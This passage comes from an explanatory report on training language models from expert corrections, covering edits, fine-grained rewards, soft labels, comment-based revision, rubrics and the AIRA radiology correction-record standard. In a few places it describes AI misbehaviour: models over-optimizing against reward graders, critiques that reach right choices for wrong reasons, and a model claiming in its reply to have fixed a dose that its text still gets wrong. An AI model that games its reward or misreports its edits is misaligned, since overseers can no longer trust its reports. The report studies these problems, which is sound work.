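| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning on partially edited summaries barely helped, as the team's theory predicts. If an edit has at least a one-in-three chance of producing the ideal text, the theory guarantees only that edited texts will be at most two-thirds as far from the ideal as the drafts. Collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't close the remaining gap. A hospital whose doctors catch a third of the errors would face a similar limit.

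DPO did better with partial edits, but on summaries with full edits it did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output. The combined loss was by far the best method for summaries but did not improve emails with partial edits. The method in the last row tried each trained model on users and increasingly chose the one whose texts they edited least. It was never the best method, but it improved on the untrained model in all four columns. The simulated users' preferences were about style, so these results don't show how well a model would learn a dosing rule from edits.

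### Rewards for parts of a text

A highlight on "5 mg" shows where the draft went wrong, so the developer can penalise that part alone. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried this with long answers to factual questions. Online workers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable sentences, and answers with missing information. The team trained one reward model for each problem and combined their scores:

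reward for a part = sum over error types of (weight × score) − β log (π / π₀)

For the first two types, the score is +1 if the reward model detects no error in that part and −1 if it detects one. The last term penalises moving away from the starting model, much as β does in DPO. With the team's weights, the sentence "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" would gain 0.3 for relevance and lose 0.5 for accuracy, a total of −0.2. A relevant and accurate sentence would get 0.8. If the whole summary got a single reward, the model would need many examples to learn which sentence had lowered that reward.

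Marking one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing every pair among four answers. A model trained on marks made fewer factual errors than one trained on those comparisons. On overall quality, people preferred the first model's answers in 30.5% of cases and the second's in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. The advantage is modest, and the experiment used T5-large, a very small model by today's standards.

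The rewards also conflicted with each other. Without the relevance reward, answers became about 75% longer because the model copied passages from its sources. Without the accuracy reward, answers were short and direct but often made up. A hospital using this method would have to choose the reward weights, which determine how much completeness it gives up for a shorter summary.

More recent work uses marks to produce a better text. CH-Wang and colleagues asked four annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in a model's long answers and to tick reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, and each version formed a preference pair with the next. This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers. Annotators took 455 seconds to mark and compare two answers, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds they took to compare them without marking them. They had to read both answers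 carefully in either case.

Four people then compared answers from the trained models. Their choices were used to give each model an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, as in chess. The model trained on successive rewrites scored 1634, and the one trained on ordinary choices between two answers scored 1465. With a gap that size, the higher-rated model would win about 73% of comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. A model trained only on pairs of first and last versions scored almost as high (1612). Fine-tuning on the final versions alone barely changed the rating (1377, compared with 1383 before training).

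The annotators rarely marked the same spans. CH-Wang and colleagues treat this as natural variation in taste, which is reasonable for answers about restaurant reviews. Two doctors highlighting different doses in the same summary would be more worrying. The method also relies on the model to supply the right dose if the doctor ticks only "wrong dose".

### How much better is the edited version?

A preference pair doesn't show whether the doctor fixed a comma or an overdose. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators to say how much better the preferred answer was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The reward model's loss included the rating as a margin, m:

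L = −log σ( r(A) − r(B) − m )

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected texts. In the larger of the two versions tested, the margin m was 3, 2, 1 or 0, depending on the rating. Suppose the reward model scores the corrected summary one point above the draft. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. If the doctor rated the correction "significantly better" (m = 3), the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores much further apart. A margin can also come from the difference between separate quality ratings, so answers rated 5 and 2 would have a margin of 3.

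The larger margin improved the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% across all pairs. It also made the model's scores more extreme, which can disrupt later training. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew. Meta had over a million comparisons, so a margin might help more at a hospital with a few thousand. Most developers still reduce ratings such as "significantly better" to "chosen" and "rejected", according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

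For some prompts, Llama 3's annotators also edited the better of two answers. This gave the reward model three ranked answers, with the edited one first and the rejected one last.

### A reward model trained on writers' edits

A reward model can learn from edits what a profession considers good work. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, each with about eight edits by trained writers. Every paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The team used 1,000 of these examples to train a small model, ModernBERT, to pick the better of two paragraphs and to predict a paragraph's score.

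Averaged over five test sets, the model agreed with people's judgements 74.3% of the time. A version trained only on the scores reached 73.4%, and one trained only on the pairs reached 67.7%. This suggests that asking editors for a quick rating as well as an edit could be worthwhile.

The average combines very different results. The model was right 99.8% of the time on one set that compared human writing with AI writing, but a commercial AI detector scored 100% on the same set, so the model may partly have learned to recognise AI text. When both passages were written by humans, it was right 67.3% of the time. On choices made by ordinary chatbot users, it scored 51%, about the same as guessing. Because the test sets differ in size, counting every judgement equally would lower the average to about 70%.

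Language models fine-tuned on the writers' edits produced 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random revision and the revision with the highest reward score. The highest-scoring revision had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than a point. When the scores were within half a point of each other, an individual writer agreed with the model only 55% of the time. Choosing the best of 20 revisions is also a milder test of the reward model than prolonged training against its scores, which can lead to over-optimization.

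### Whose style does the model learn?

A model trained on edits learns the editors' tastes along with their corrections. Many of the people who edited and ranked texts for Chakrabarty and colleagues came through university creative-writing programmes, so the 66% agreement may partly reflect shared training. The 51% figure for ordinary users' choices suggests that the editors' and rankers' standards don't apply everywhere.

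The team later retrained the reward model to compare AI systems with literary authors. The researchers added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, scoring each paragraph 10, and 80 by published students, scoring each 7.5. The new model rated award-winning authors above every AI system, which partly reflects the high scores the researchers had assigned.

If one doctor in a hospital reviews far more drafts than her colleagues and always turns paragraphs into lists, the model may start giving everyone lists. A developer can limit how much of the training data comes from any one person, or leave out edits that the doctor labels as matters of taste. The developer could also train a separate version for each doctor, but a model can still apply a preference in the wrong place. In Misra and colleagues' simulation, one user wanted an inquisitive summary with emojis, but the model wrote it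 as questions and answers, a style that belonged to a different kind of article.

### Training on uncertain answers

If an expert is unsure, a yes/no label tells the model to be certain anyway. Take the version of the case in which the chart lists two weights, 58 kg and 63 kg, and the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that 5 mg is wrong. A soft label records 0.5 for "wrong" and 0.5 for "right". Training then minimises the cross-entropy:

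L = −(p₁ log f₁ + p₂ log f₂ + …)

Each p is the probability the expert gave to an answer, and each f is the model's probability for the same answer. The loss is lowest when every f equals its p. With a hard label, one p is 1 and the rest are 0, which pushes the model towards complete certainty.

Earlier researchers had made soft labels for a set of low-resolution photos by asking about 50 people per photo to choose one category each, then counting the votes. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked each person for probabilities instead. Their 248 online workers gave the most likely of ten categories and its probability, could add a second, and ticked any that were impossible. They were also asked to consider how 100 other workers might respond, so the probabilities don't reflect only personal confidence.

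With about six people per photo, these labels trained models roughly as well as votes from 51 people. Each answer took 32 seconds instead of 1.8, so the total time per photo was about 190 seconds, compared with 90 for the votes. The method could still suit a field with few specialists because it needs fewer people. Its advantage was clearest with only one or two people per photo.

The stated probabilities may have added little. When Collins and colleagues kept each person's top two categories and split the probability equally between them, the models did almost as well. The researchers conclude that the stated probabilities help, but the differences were within the margins of error. Choosing two categories would take an estimated 13 seconds.

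Asking several people also corrects some wrong labels, which could account for part of the benefit. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They recruited 480 online annotators to label images of handwritten digits and artificial images made by blending two digits. For each image, annotators answered yes, no or unsure for every digit from 0 to 9. About six people labelled each image, and in the main version "unsure" counted half as much as "yes".

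The table shows results for LeNet, the most accurate of three small models. The last column shows how far the model's probabilities are from people's answers (KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect match).

| Images | Accuracy gain from corrected labels | Further gain from soft labels | Mismatch, corrected → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, people agreed | −0.4 points | +1.6 points | 0.18 → 0.18 |
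| Handwritten, people disagreed | −0.2 | +2.9 | 1.66 → 0.67 |
| Artificial, people agreed | +14.8 | +4.0 | 0.27 → 0.26 |
| Artificial, people disagreed | +4.4 | +4.4 | 0.91 → 0.48 |

Most handwritten digits already had the right label, so relabelling didn't help and the small gains came from the soft labels. For the artificial digits on which people agreed, correcting the labels mattered far more. Soft labels greatly reduced the mismatch where people disagreed but had no real effect otherwise.

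The mismatch score measures agreement with people, so a model that reproduced their shared mistakes would score well. The results also provide little evidence about the value of an "unsure" button, because counting "unsure" as a full "yes" worked about equally well. Neither study used professionals, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that their findings apply to medical images or language.

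### Low confidence is not low quality

An expert's doubt can lower the score of a good correction. The lowest rating in *Llama 2* combined "negligibly better" with "unsure" and received a margin of zero. An annotator who saw no important difference would have chosen the same rating as one who suspected a dangerous error but couldn't check it. That rating's share of the data grew sharply as the models improved.

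Using confidence as a soft label for a preference pair has a related problem. If the doctor is sure with probability c that the edited text is better, the loss is:

L = −c log σ(d) − (1 − c) log σ(−d)

Here d is the difference between the two texts' reward scores. The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals the stated confidence c, or d = log [c / (1 − c)]. The best value of d is therefore 4.6 when a doctor is 99% sure that a ward name is misspelt, but only 0.4 when she is 60% sure that a dose is wrong. The reward model would learn to penalise the misspelling more than ten times as heavily as the wrong dose.

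Keeping confidence and severity separate avoids this. A model can learn the probability that a line is wrong, using the doctor's confidence as a soft label, and the developer can then multiply that probability by a penalty for severity. If a minor error carries 1 point and a critical one 25, the penalty is about 1 point for the misspelling and 0.6 × 25 = 15 points for the suspected dose error.

### Storing corrections as rules

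The methods so far change the numbers inside a model, so nobody can read what it has learned from a correction. A system can instead store corrections as explicit rules and leave the model unchanged. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a table of 159 cancer-trial records. Some questions need facts that the table only implies. For example, it may list the drug nivolumab but not the protein it targets, PD-1.

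The system learns from corrections in four steps:

1. An expert corrects the values in an answer.
2. The system groups corrections on the same topic, and a language model writes a short program that reproduces them.
3. If there are at least six different values, the system holds back 30% of them. It accepts the program only if it gets at least 90% right both on these and on the values used to write it.
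4. Later questions on that topic use the stored program.

Corrections on 299 questions produced 24 programs. On 1,201 other questions, the F1 score for these implied values, which penalises both missing and wrong ones, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. The improvement came from about a third of the topics. For example, the score on questions about dosing schedules rose from 21% to 93%. To check that the system hadn't just memorised answers, the researchers repeated the test with corrections from half of the trials. Accuracy on values from the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%.

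The researchers simulated the corrections by supplying the reference answers, and no clinician used the system. The results therefore don't show how much work an expert would have to do or what would happen if some corrections were wrong.

On one topic, drugs that block blood-vessel growth, the F1 score across 17 questions fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system applied a rule from a related topic. Roy Choudhury and colleagues want an expert to approve every rule before use, but in their experiment the system automatically approved rules that passed its checks.

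A language model given only corrected apixaban doses might write the rule "give 2.5 mg to anyone aged 80 or over". The rule would pass the automatic check if every patient aged 80 or over in the sample also weighed 60 kg or less, but a pharmacist who read it could spot the missing conditions in seconds.

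## How do models learn from written comments?

A written comment can include the conditions that a corrected number leaves out, such as the patient's age and weight in the apixaban case. If the doctor only scored the draft 3 out of 10, the model would need many more examples to narrow down what she objected to.

But a developer can't use the comment as it stands to train the model. Supervised fine-tuning needs a text to imitate, and reinforcement learning needs a numerical score. A model fine-tuned on the comment would learn to write comments about summaries instead of better summaries. Adding the comment to the prompt can fix the current draft, but it doesn't change the model, so the next draft may repeat the error.

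Developers have four main ways to turn comments into something a model can learn from.

| Method | What happens to the doctor's comment |
|---|---|
| Revise and train | The model rewrites the summary using the comment, then learns to write that version from the chart alone |
| Train a commenter | A model learns to write similar comments about other summaries |
| Teach a reward model the reasons | The reward model learns to prefer 2.5 mg because of the patient's age and weight |
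| Write a rubric | "Check age, weight and creatinine before giving an apixaban dose" joins a list for grading or writing |

### Training on revised answers

To revise its output, a model must be able to follow a comment, and in 2022 few could. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a test in which GPT-3 models had to remove up to three specified words from a sentence. Only the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time.

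Even a model that revises well may go on writing poor first drafts. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested two ways to make comments improve the first attempt. In self-distillation, the model answers a question, receives a comment and answers again. Training then makes the second answer more likely in response to the original question, without the comment. The size and direction of the change depend on this difference:

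A = score of the second answer − average score of the first answers

Suppose a right answer to a puzzle scores 1 point, a wrong one scores 0, and a quarter of the first answers are right. The average first answer then scores 0.25, so a correct second answer gets +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. A more common approach compares each second answer with the average second answer. If the comments were so good that every second answer was right, all those differences would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

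In feedback prediction, the model learns to predict the comment that its own answer received, using the loss −log p(comment | question, answer). The loss doesn't include a corrected answer, but predicting a comment such as "you assumed that B was lying" requires the model to identify the faulty step. The trained model can also comment on its own answers when no one else does, though the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

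Song and colleagues added each method to ordinary reinforcement learning when training Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The table gives the model's results on first attempts, without comments. "Practice at revising" means the model was trained with comments but with neither new method.

| Task | Before training | Scores only | Practice at revising | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
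| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (grid puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were large on the logic puzzles and small in maths. On the grid puzzles, practice at revising was nearly enough by itself. Self-distillation worked less well when the researchers replaced the comments with a bare "correct" or "incorrect", so part of its benefit came from the content of the comments, not just from a second try.

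The comments came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, so the small model may have benefited from fuller explanations than a busy expert would write. The puzzles and maths problems also have known answers, so if a bad comment leads to a wrong revision, the revision scores poorly and training makes it less likely. When a doctor comments on a discharge summary, there is no known answer to score the revision against. If the doctor misremembers the weight limit for apixaban, the model may revise the dose accordingly, and without an independent check, training would reinforce the mistake.

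### Comments from 7,000 people

For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected comments from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries, who assessed AI answers to general, scientific, coding and multilingual requests. Those who worked on science and coding had relevant qualifications, such as a degree or experience in software engineering.

Each comment had 2 to 10 sentences and began with "The response is [not/slightly/partially/mostly/perfectly] helpful", followed by free text. The team relied heavily on this five-point rating. Three to five people commented on each answer, and the team kept the three comments whose ratings agreed most. It removed answers where even those three ratings differed widely.

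The team had looked at early comments and concluded that people whose ratings differed from the others' tended to be mistaken. That may be a reasonable assumption for general requests, but in a hospital it could lead to discarding the rating of the only reviewer who checked the dose.

Separate annotators edited the answers using the comments. At first, many ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Some of those answers later got a second edit that did follow the comments, and the team kept the earlier versions as examples of bad edits.

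The form did not record which comments an editor had used. Editors wrote a short summary of their changes, so the team used a language model to guess which comments each summary addressed. The model linked an average of 2.3 comments to each edit. This method misses any comment that an editor acted on but didn't mention. It can also attribute a change to a comment when the editor would have made that change anyway.

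The resulting data included 81,642 answers with comments and 14,461 with edits. The team used this data to train two versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one to write comments and one to edit answers in response to comments.

After fine-tuning, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults. The team suspects this happened because copying the original already gives a low loss when the training edits are light, a common problem with this kind of fine-tuning. The copying stopped after further training with a reward model that preferred good edits to both bad edits and unchanged answers.

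Together, the commenting and editing models raised Llama 3.3's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger model, Nemotron, improved only from 85.0 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error. With many drafts and comments per request, Nemotron reached 91.0. Choosing the best of 16 drafts without comments took a similar amount of computing and scored 88.5. In a small test, human judges rated the improved answers better in 16 cases, worse in 7 and about the same in 21, a difference that could be due to chance.

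The comments seemed to help only with hard requests. The team trained another editing model on the same edits without the comments. It did better than the version with comments on a test of easy questions (67.4 compared with 64.4) but worse on Arena Hard (84.5 compared with 86.4). An answer to an easy question may need only general polishing, which a model can learn from the edits alone.

The team also fine-tuned models on the improved answers to make their first attempts better. Nemotron's score on Arena Hard rose from 85.0 to 88.4, and Llama 3.3's rose from 62.4 to 88.8. But Llama's training answers had started as Nemotron's drafts, so much of its gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

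### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually train them by checking only the choice, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such critiques with the human comments in HelpSteer3. They counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with the main points of the human comment, so a different but valid reason could also count as a flaw. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 44% for one small model built for this task.

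The human comments made it much easier for models to identify bad critiques. On a small sample of 49 hand-labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged a critique directly and 92% when it compared the critique's main points with a person's. For GPT-5 mini, accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. The researchers then trained reward models, giving 1 point for a correct choice, a bonus if the critique also matched the human comment, and nothing for a wrong choice.

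Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turned each human comment into a checklist instead. A helper model labels every point on the list as covered, missing or wrong in the reward model's critique, then calculates a score:

score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points the critique covers correctly, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. Suppose the doctor's comment gives three points: the dose should be 2.5 mg, the patient is 84, and she weighs 52 kg. A critique that omits her weight scores 4/5, or 0.8. One that gives her weight as 62 kg scores 4/6, or 0.67, so a false reason lowers the score more than a missing one.

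The team had 12,000 examples with human comments and 48,000 that showed only which answer people preferred. The helper model learned from the commented examples and then wrote checklists for the other 48,000. The table gives the average accuracy on seven tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human comments | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Rewarding correct choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
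| Also rewarding similarity to human comments | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Also rewarding checklist points | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Training the smaller model to imitate people's comments made it worse, and rewarding overall similarity added almost nothing to rewarding correct choices. Only the checklists clearly helped. The imitation test used only the 12,000 commented examples, which put it at a disadvantage. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the original checklists from the human comments, so some of the improvement may come from what that model added.

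### How many comments does a model need?

Ye and Benton measured how much expert judgement can be saved by a training loop that pauses to collect fresh expert feedback when over-optimization occurs. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. Stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, acted as the expert. For each output, the expert wrote a long critique and gave a score out of 100. A weaker grader, based on the model being trained, learned from these critiques and supplied the rewards.

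Training directly on the expert's scores raised quality by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans, but it took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. Ye and Benton treat this improvement as the full performance gap and report the share that each cheaper method recovered:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

Recovering 35% of the gap for stories therefore means a gain of about 14 points.

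| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric in the grader's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the grader on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the grader on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

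For the prompting method, the expert model wrote rubrics from ten graded examples at a time. The researchers generated 10 or 20 candidate prompts, kept the three whose grades agreed best with the expert's, and checked for over-optimization every 50 training steps. They used most of the expert judgements to choose between prompts and make these checks. Later rounds of feedback added little. For experiment plans, the rubrics did no better than the grader's original prompt. Choosing outputs where the grader was most uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than choosing at random.

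Fine-tuning recovered much more but needed a large initial batch of critiques. With a small one, the grader's agreement with the expert fell before it improved, so Ye and Benton recommend starting with thousands. They then updated the grader every few hundred steps.

For stories, they also trained a grader to predict the expert's scores without the critiques. It had as many examples as the fine-tuned grader that recovered the whole gap, but fresh scores restored its agreement with the expert only briefly, and the model over-optimized against it within 200 steps of every update. This grader also gave its score without writing any reasoning first, so the lack of critiques, the lack of reasoning, or both could explain why it did worse.

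In another version, the researchers gave the grader the expert's critique while it assessed a story. They removed assessments that mentioned the critique, then trained the grader to write the remaining ones without it. This recovered about 80% of the gap, whether the grader had been given the critique alone or the critique plus the score. If this result holds for people, an expert who has explained what is wrong may not also need to give a score.

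The experiments show that detailed, fairly consistent critiques can train a weaker grader, but not that a doctor's comments would work as well. The expert model always wrote at length and was not affected by fatigue. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores typically varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100. Even the setting that used 20 times fewer judgements needed roughly 7,500 critiques. At five minutes each, about the time evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* took to explain a choice aloud, these would take a person 625 hours. The study covered two tasks, with one or two training runs for each method.

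### Turning comments into a rubric

A rubric is easier to inspect than a trained grader. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) derived rubrics from comments attached to particular passages. Each criterion states when it applies, what to say, how it differs from similar criteria and which past comments illustrate it.

A language model first drafts the rubric from a set of comments, then uses it to predict what the reviewer said about each highlighted passage. It compares the predictions with the real comments and can add a criterion if it missed a concern, or narrow a criterion's conditions if it applied that criterion in the wrong place. The team repeated this for ten rounds.

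For research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine. One new criterion covered literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. Another covered strengths, such as a clear statement of a study's limitations.

On a scale of 0 to 10, the match between predicted and actual comments on new texts rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.66 with the first draft of one and 4.93 after refinement. Showing the model the three most similar past comments gave 3.97. Only two of the nine tasks used real reviewers' comments, and their gains were smaller, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for student essays. In the other seven, a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric. The score for one of these, on cybersecurity, rose from 1.18 to 7.43. It is presumably easier to recover a rubric from comments based on one than from comments that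 reflect a reviewer's habits and passing thoughts.

The rubrics also helped a model revise poor drafts in six of the synthetic tasks. After three rounds, drafts revised without a learned rubric met 3.4 more of the original criteria, while those revised with the refined rubric met 4.3 more. The rubric did not help on the education task.

A good rubric is useful only if the grader applies it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test of this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria. The researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion without changing the conversation or the answer, so the verdict should also have reversed. It reversed for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma and 32.2% of answers by Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Still, a hospital that adds a dosing rule to its rubric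 should test the grader on pairs of summaries that differ only in the dose.

### Could the model have found the error alone?

A comment is worth an expert's time only if it gives the model information it can't infer on its own. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by planting errors, such as omitted details, swapped names and reversed conditions, in good answers to 500 difficult requests. One model then revised each answer twice, once with a comment and once without. The table shows how often it fixed the planted error. The two middle columns come from a smaller sample.

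| Model | No comment | "This is wrong" | Comment names the problem | Comment explains the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 60% | 66% | 81% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 43% and 78% for Qwen3-8B without a comment and with the full one.)

About a third of the improvement came from telling the model that its answer was wrong, which a reject button can also do. The rest came from the content of the comment. Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, needed the comment much less often. Out of 2,000 damaged answers, it fixed 205 only when it had the comment, compared with 574 for Qwen3-8B.

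The team repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after removing those about personal taste, such as a request to make a recipe vegan. The share of problems fixed rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors, because a language model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its agreement with a human checker (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.24 for the real complaints, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The measure also favours the revision that had access to the complaint, because it is based on whether the answer does what the user asked, not whether it is better overall.

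When a judge model compared the two revisions as a whole, it often preferred the one made without a comment. On the planted errors, it preferred Gemini's revision without the comment 38% of the time and the one with it 27% of the time, and the rest were ties. But it preferred Qwen's revision with the comment, by 51% to 34%. On real complaints, it preferred the revision without the comment for both models.

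Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this result to the judge. When only the revision made with the comment had fixed a planted error, the judge preferred that revision 55% of the time for Gemini and 81% for Qwen. With real complaints, the rates were 34% and 54%. Revisions made with comments more often changed the substance of an answer, while the others more often changed its style, and the judge seems to have favored the changes in style.

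This is a convincing explanation for the planted errors, where an answer that is still wrong should lose. It is less certain for the real complaints, because a model that concentrates on one complaint may neglect other faults, and the human checkers couldn't rule out new mistakes in the revisions. The researchers didn't have people compare the pairs because the answers were too long and specialised.

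The researchers expect comments to help in training too, but they tested only revisions. Their results suggest that any developer who uses a language model to select revisions for training risks discarding the very cases in which the expert supplied something the model didn't know.

### Comments that don't lead to a correction

A comment carries more information than a score only if it is specific. The HelpSteer3 team found that many comments from its trained model described an answer's quality without suggesting improvements. Of the three comments given to the editing model, only about two were useful. The team therefore generated more comments and prioritized those containing words such as "however", "lack" and "improve". A doctor's comment that a draft is "not great on meds" would be just as hard to act on, and a model asked to revise the draft might change a correct dose.

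Comments can also conflict. One doctor may want a shorter medical history, while another may want every past admission. If a developer trains a model on both comments, it could learn an average that satisfies neither doctor. A rubric would at least show the contradiction, and someone could then decide which doctor's rule applies on which ward. Yoshida and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on research proposals by using only one reviewer's comments.

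A model may fail to correct its answer even when the comment is clear and correct. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer, which it had been given, sometimes with the full solution. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. On difficult competition maths, even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points below the level they would have reached if they had used all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, they often picked the same wrong option again.

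Most of the errors that the strongest model in the study still made came after clear and accurate feedback. Jiang and colleagues call this resistance to feedback, but in some cases the model may have been unable to do the step that the comment described. The models in the study are also old. The newer Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% of the planted errors in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test, although the comments in that test explained the fix, while those in the maths test did not give away the answer.

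A model's reply is therefore poor evidence that it has followed a comment. For example, it could write "I have adjusted the dose for age and weight" above a summary whose patient instructions still list 5 mg. Software can detect a revision that is identical to the draft, but here someone has to check every mention of the dose before the revision becomes a training example.

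## What should a machine-readable correction record contain?

A correction record is a machine-readable account of one reviewed output and what the expert did with it. Each later use needs a different part of it. A preference pair needs the full text before and after the edit, while a calibration check needs the expert's stated confidence and a later verdict. If the software doesn't save each of these when it is produced, nobody can reliably reconstruct it.

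### A standard from radiology

Radiology already has a draft standard for such records, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)*. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), which sets rules for linking medical systems, published it in June 2025 for trial implementation, so companies can build and test it before IHE finalises it. AIRA covers findings that AI systems store in DICOM, the standard format for medical images and related data. Hospitals can use AIRA to pass only the valid findings on to other doctors and to monitor how often the AI is wrong.

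An "AI result" is the smallest unit a reviewer can assess. Depending on the product, it can be a whole file, a finding such as a lung nodule, or one observation about the finding, such as the nodule's longest diameter. A radiologist can therefore accept a nodule but correct its diameter, but only if each result has its own identifier. A PDF gets a single status for the whole document, so a discharge summary stored that way would have the same status whether the error was a dose or a ward name.

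Each result gets one of six statuses.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The reviewer considers the result correct |
| Modified | The reviewer changed the result to make it correct |
| Rejected | The reviewer considers the result incorrect |
| Added | The AI missed the result and the reviewer added it |
| Unable to assess | The reviewer looked but still can't tell whether the result is correct |
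| Unassessed | Nobody has assessed the result |

Results that a reviewer accepts, modifies or adds must also have one of two relevance codes. "Clinically relevant" applies, for example, to a finding that the radiologist used in the report. "Relevant for Q/A analysis" applies to a correct finding that is not clinically relevant but that the hospital keeps for quality checks.

Another code gives the basis for the whole assessment. "Single human assessment" means one person reviewed the results, and "multiple human assessments" means several did. "Single report concordance" means software compared the AI's results with one person's report.

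That automatic comparison saves time, but it can be hard to interpret. *AI Result Approval for Imaging (AIRAI)* (Kämmerer, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024), the original proposal for the standard, gives the example of an AI that finds no collapsed lung and a report that doesn't mention one. The radiologist may have agreed with the AI, or both may have missed a collapsed lung.

### One report with four outcomes

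One of IHE's examples is an AI report with three findings. The reviewer accepts one, modifies one, rejects one and adds a fourth that the AI missed. Suppose all four findings are lung nodules.

| Finding | Status | In the corrected report? | Status entry links to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule A, unchanged | Accepted | Yes | Corrected report |
| Nodule B, changed from 8 mm to 11 mm | Modified | Yes | Corrected report |
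| Nodule C, actually a blood vessel | Rejected | No | Original report |
| Nodule D, missed by the AI | Added | Yes | Corrected report |

The software creates a corrected report with nodules A, B and D, and a separate status record that covers all four nodules. The archive hides the original report from ordinary users but keeps it for authorised staff. The corrected report links to the original, and the status record links to both. Nodule B keeps its identifier, so a program can compare its old and new measurements. If a second radiologist reviews the case later, her name replaces the first reviewer's as the person responsible, but the new status record links to the old one.

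The record should keep each finding's status, because summary figures depend heavily on how they are defined. IHE defines the "prevalence of correct results" as accepted findings divided by accepted plus modified findings, which gives 1/2, or 50%, for this report. The "prevalence of incorrect results" adds up the modified, rejected and added findings but divides by the same number, which gives 3/2, or 150%. A hospital that kept the four statuses could recalculate these figures with a better formula, which it couldn't do from the percentages alone.

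### What does AIRA leave out?

AIRA's template has no field for a reason, a severity, a confidence level or a comment. IHE also made the template non-extensible, so a company that wants to record these has to store them elsewhere.

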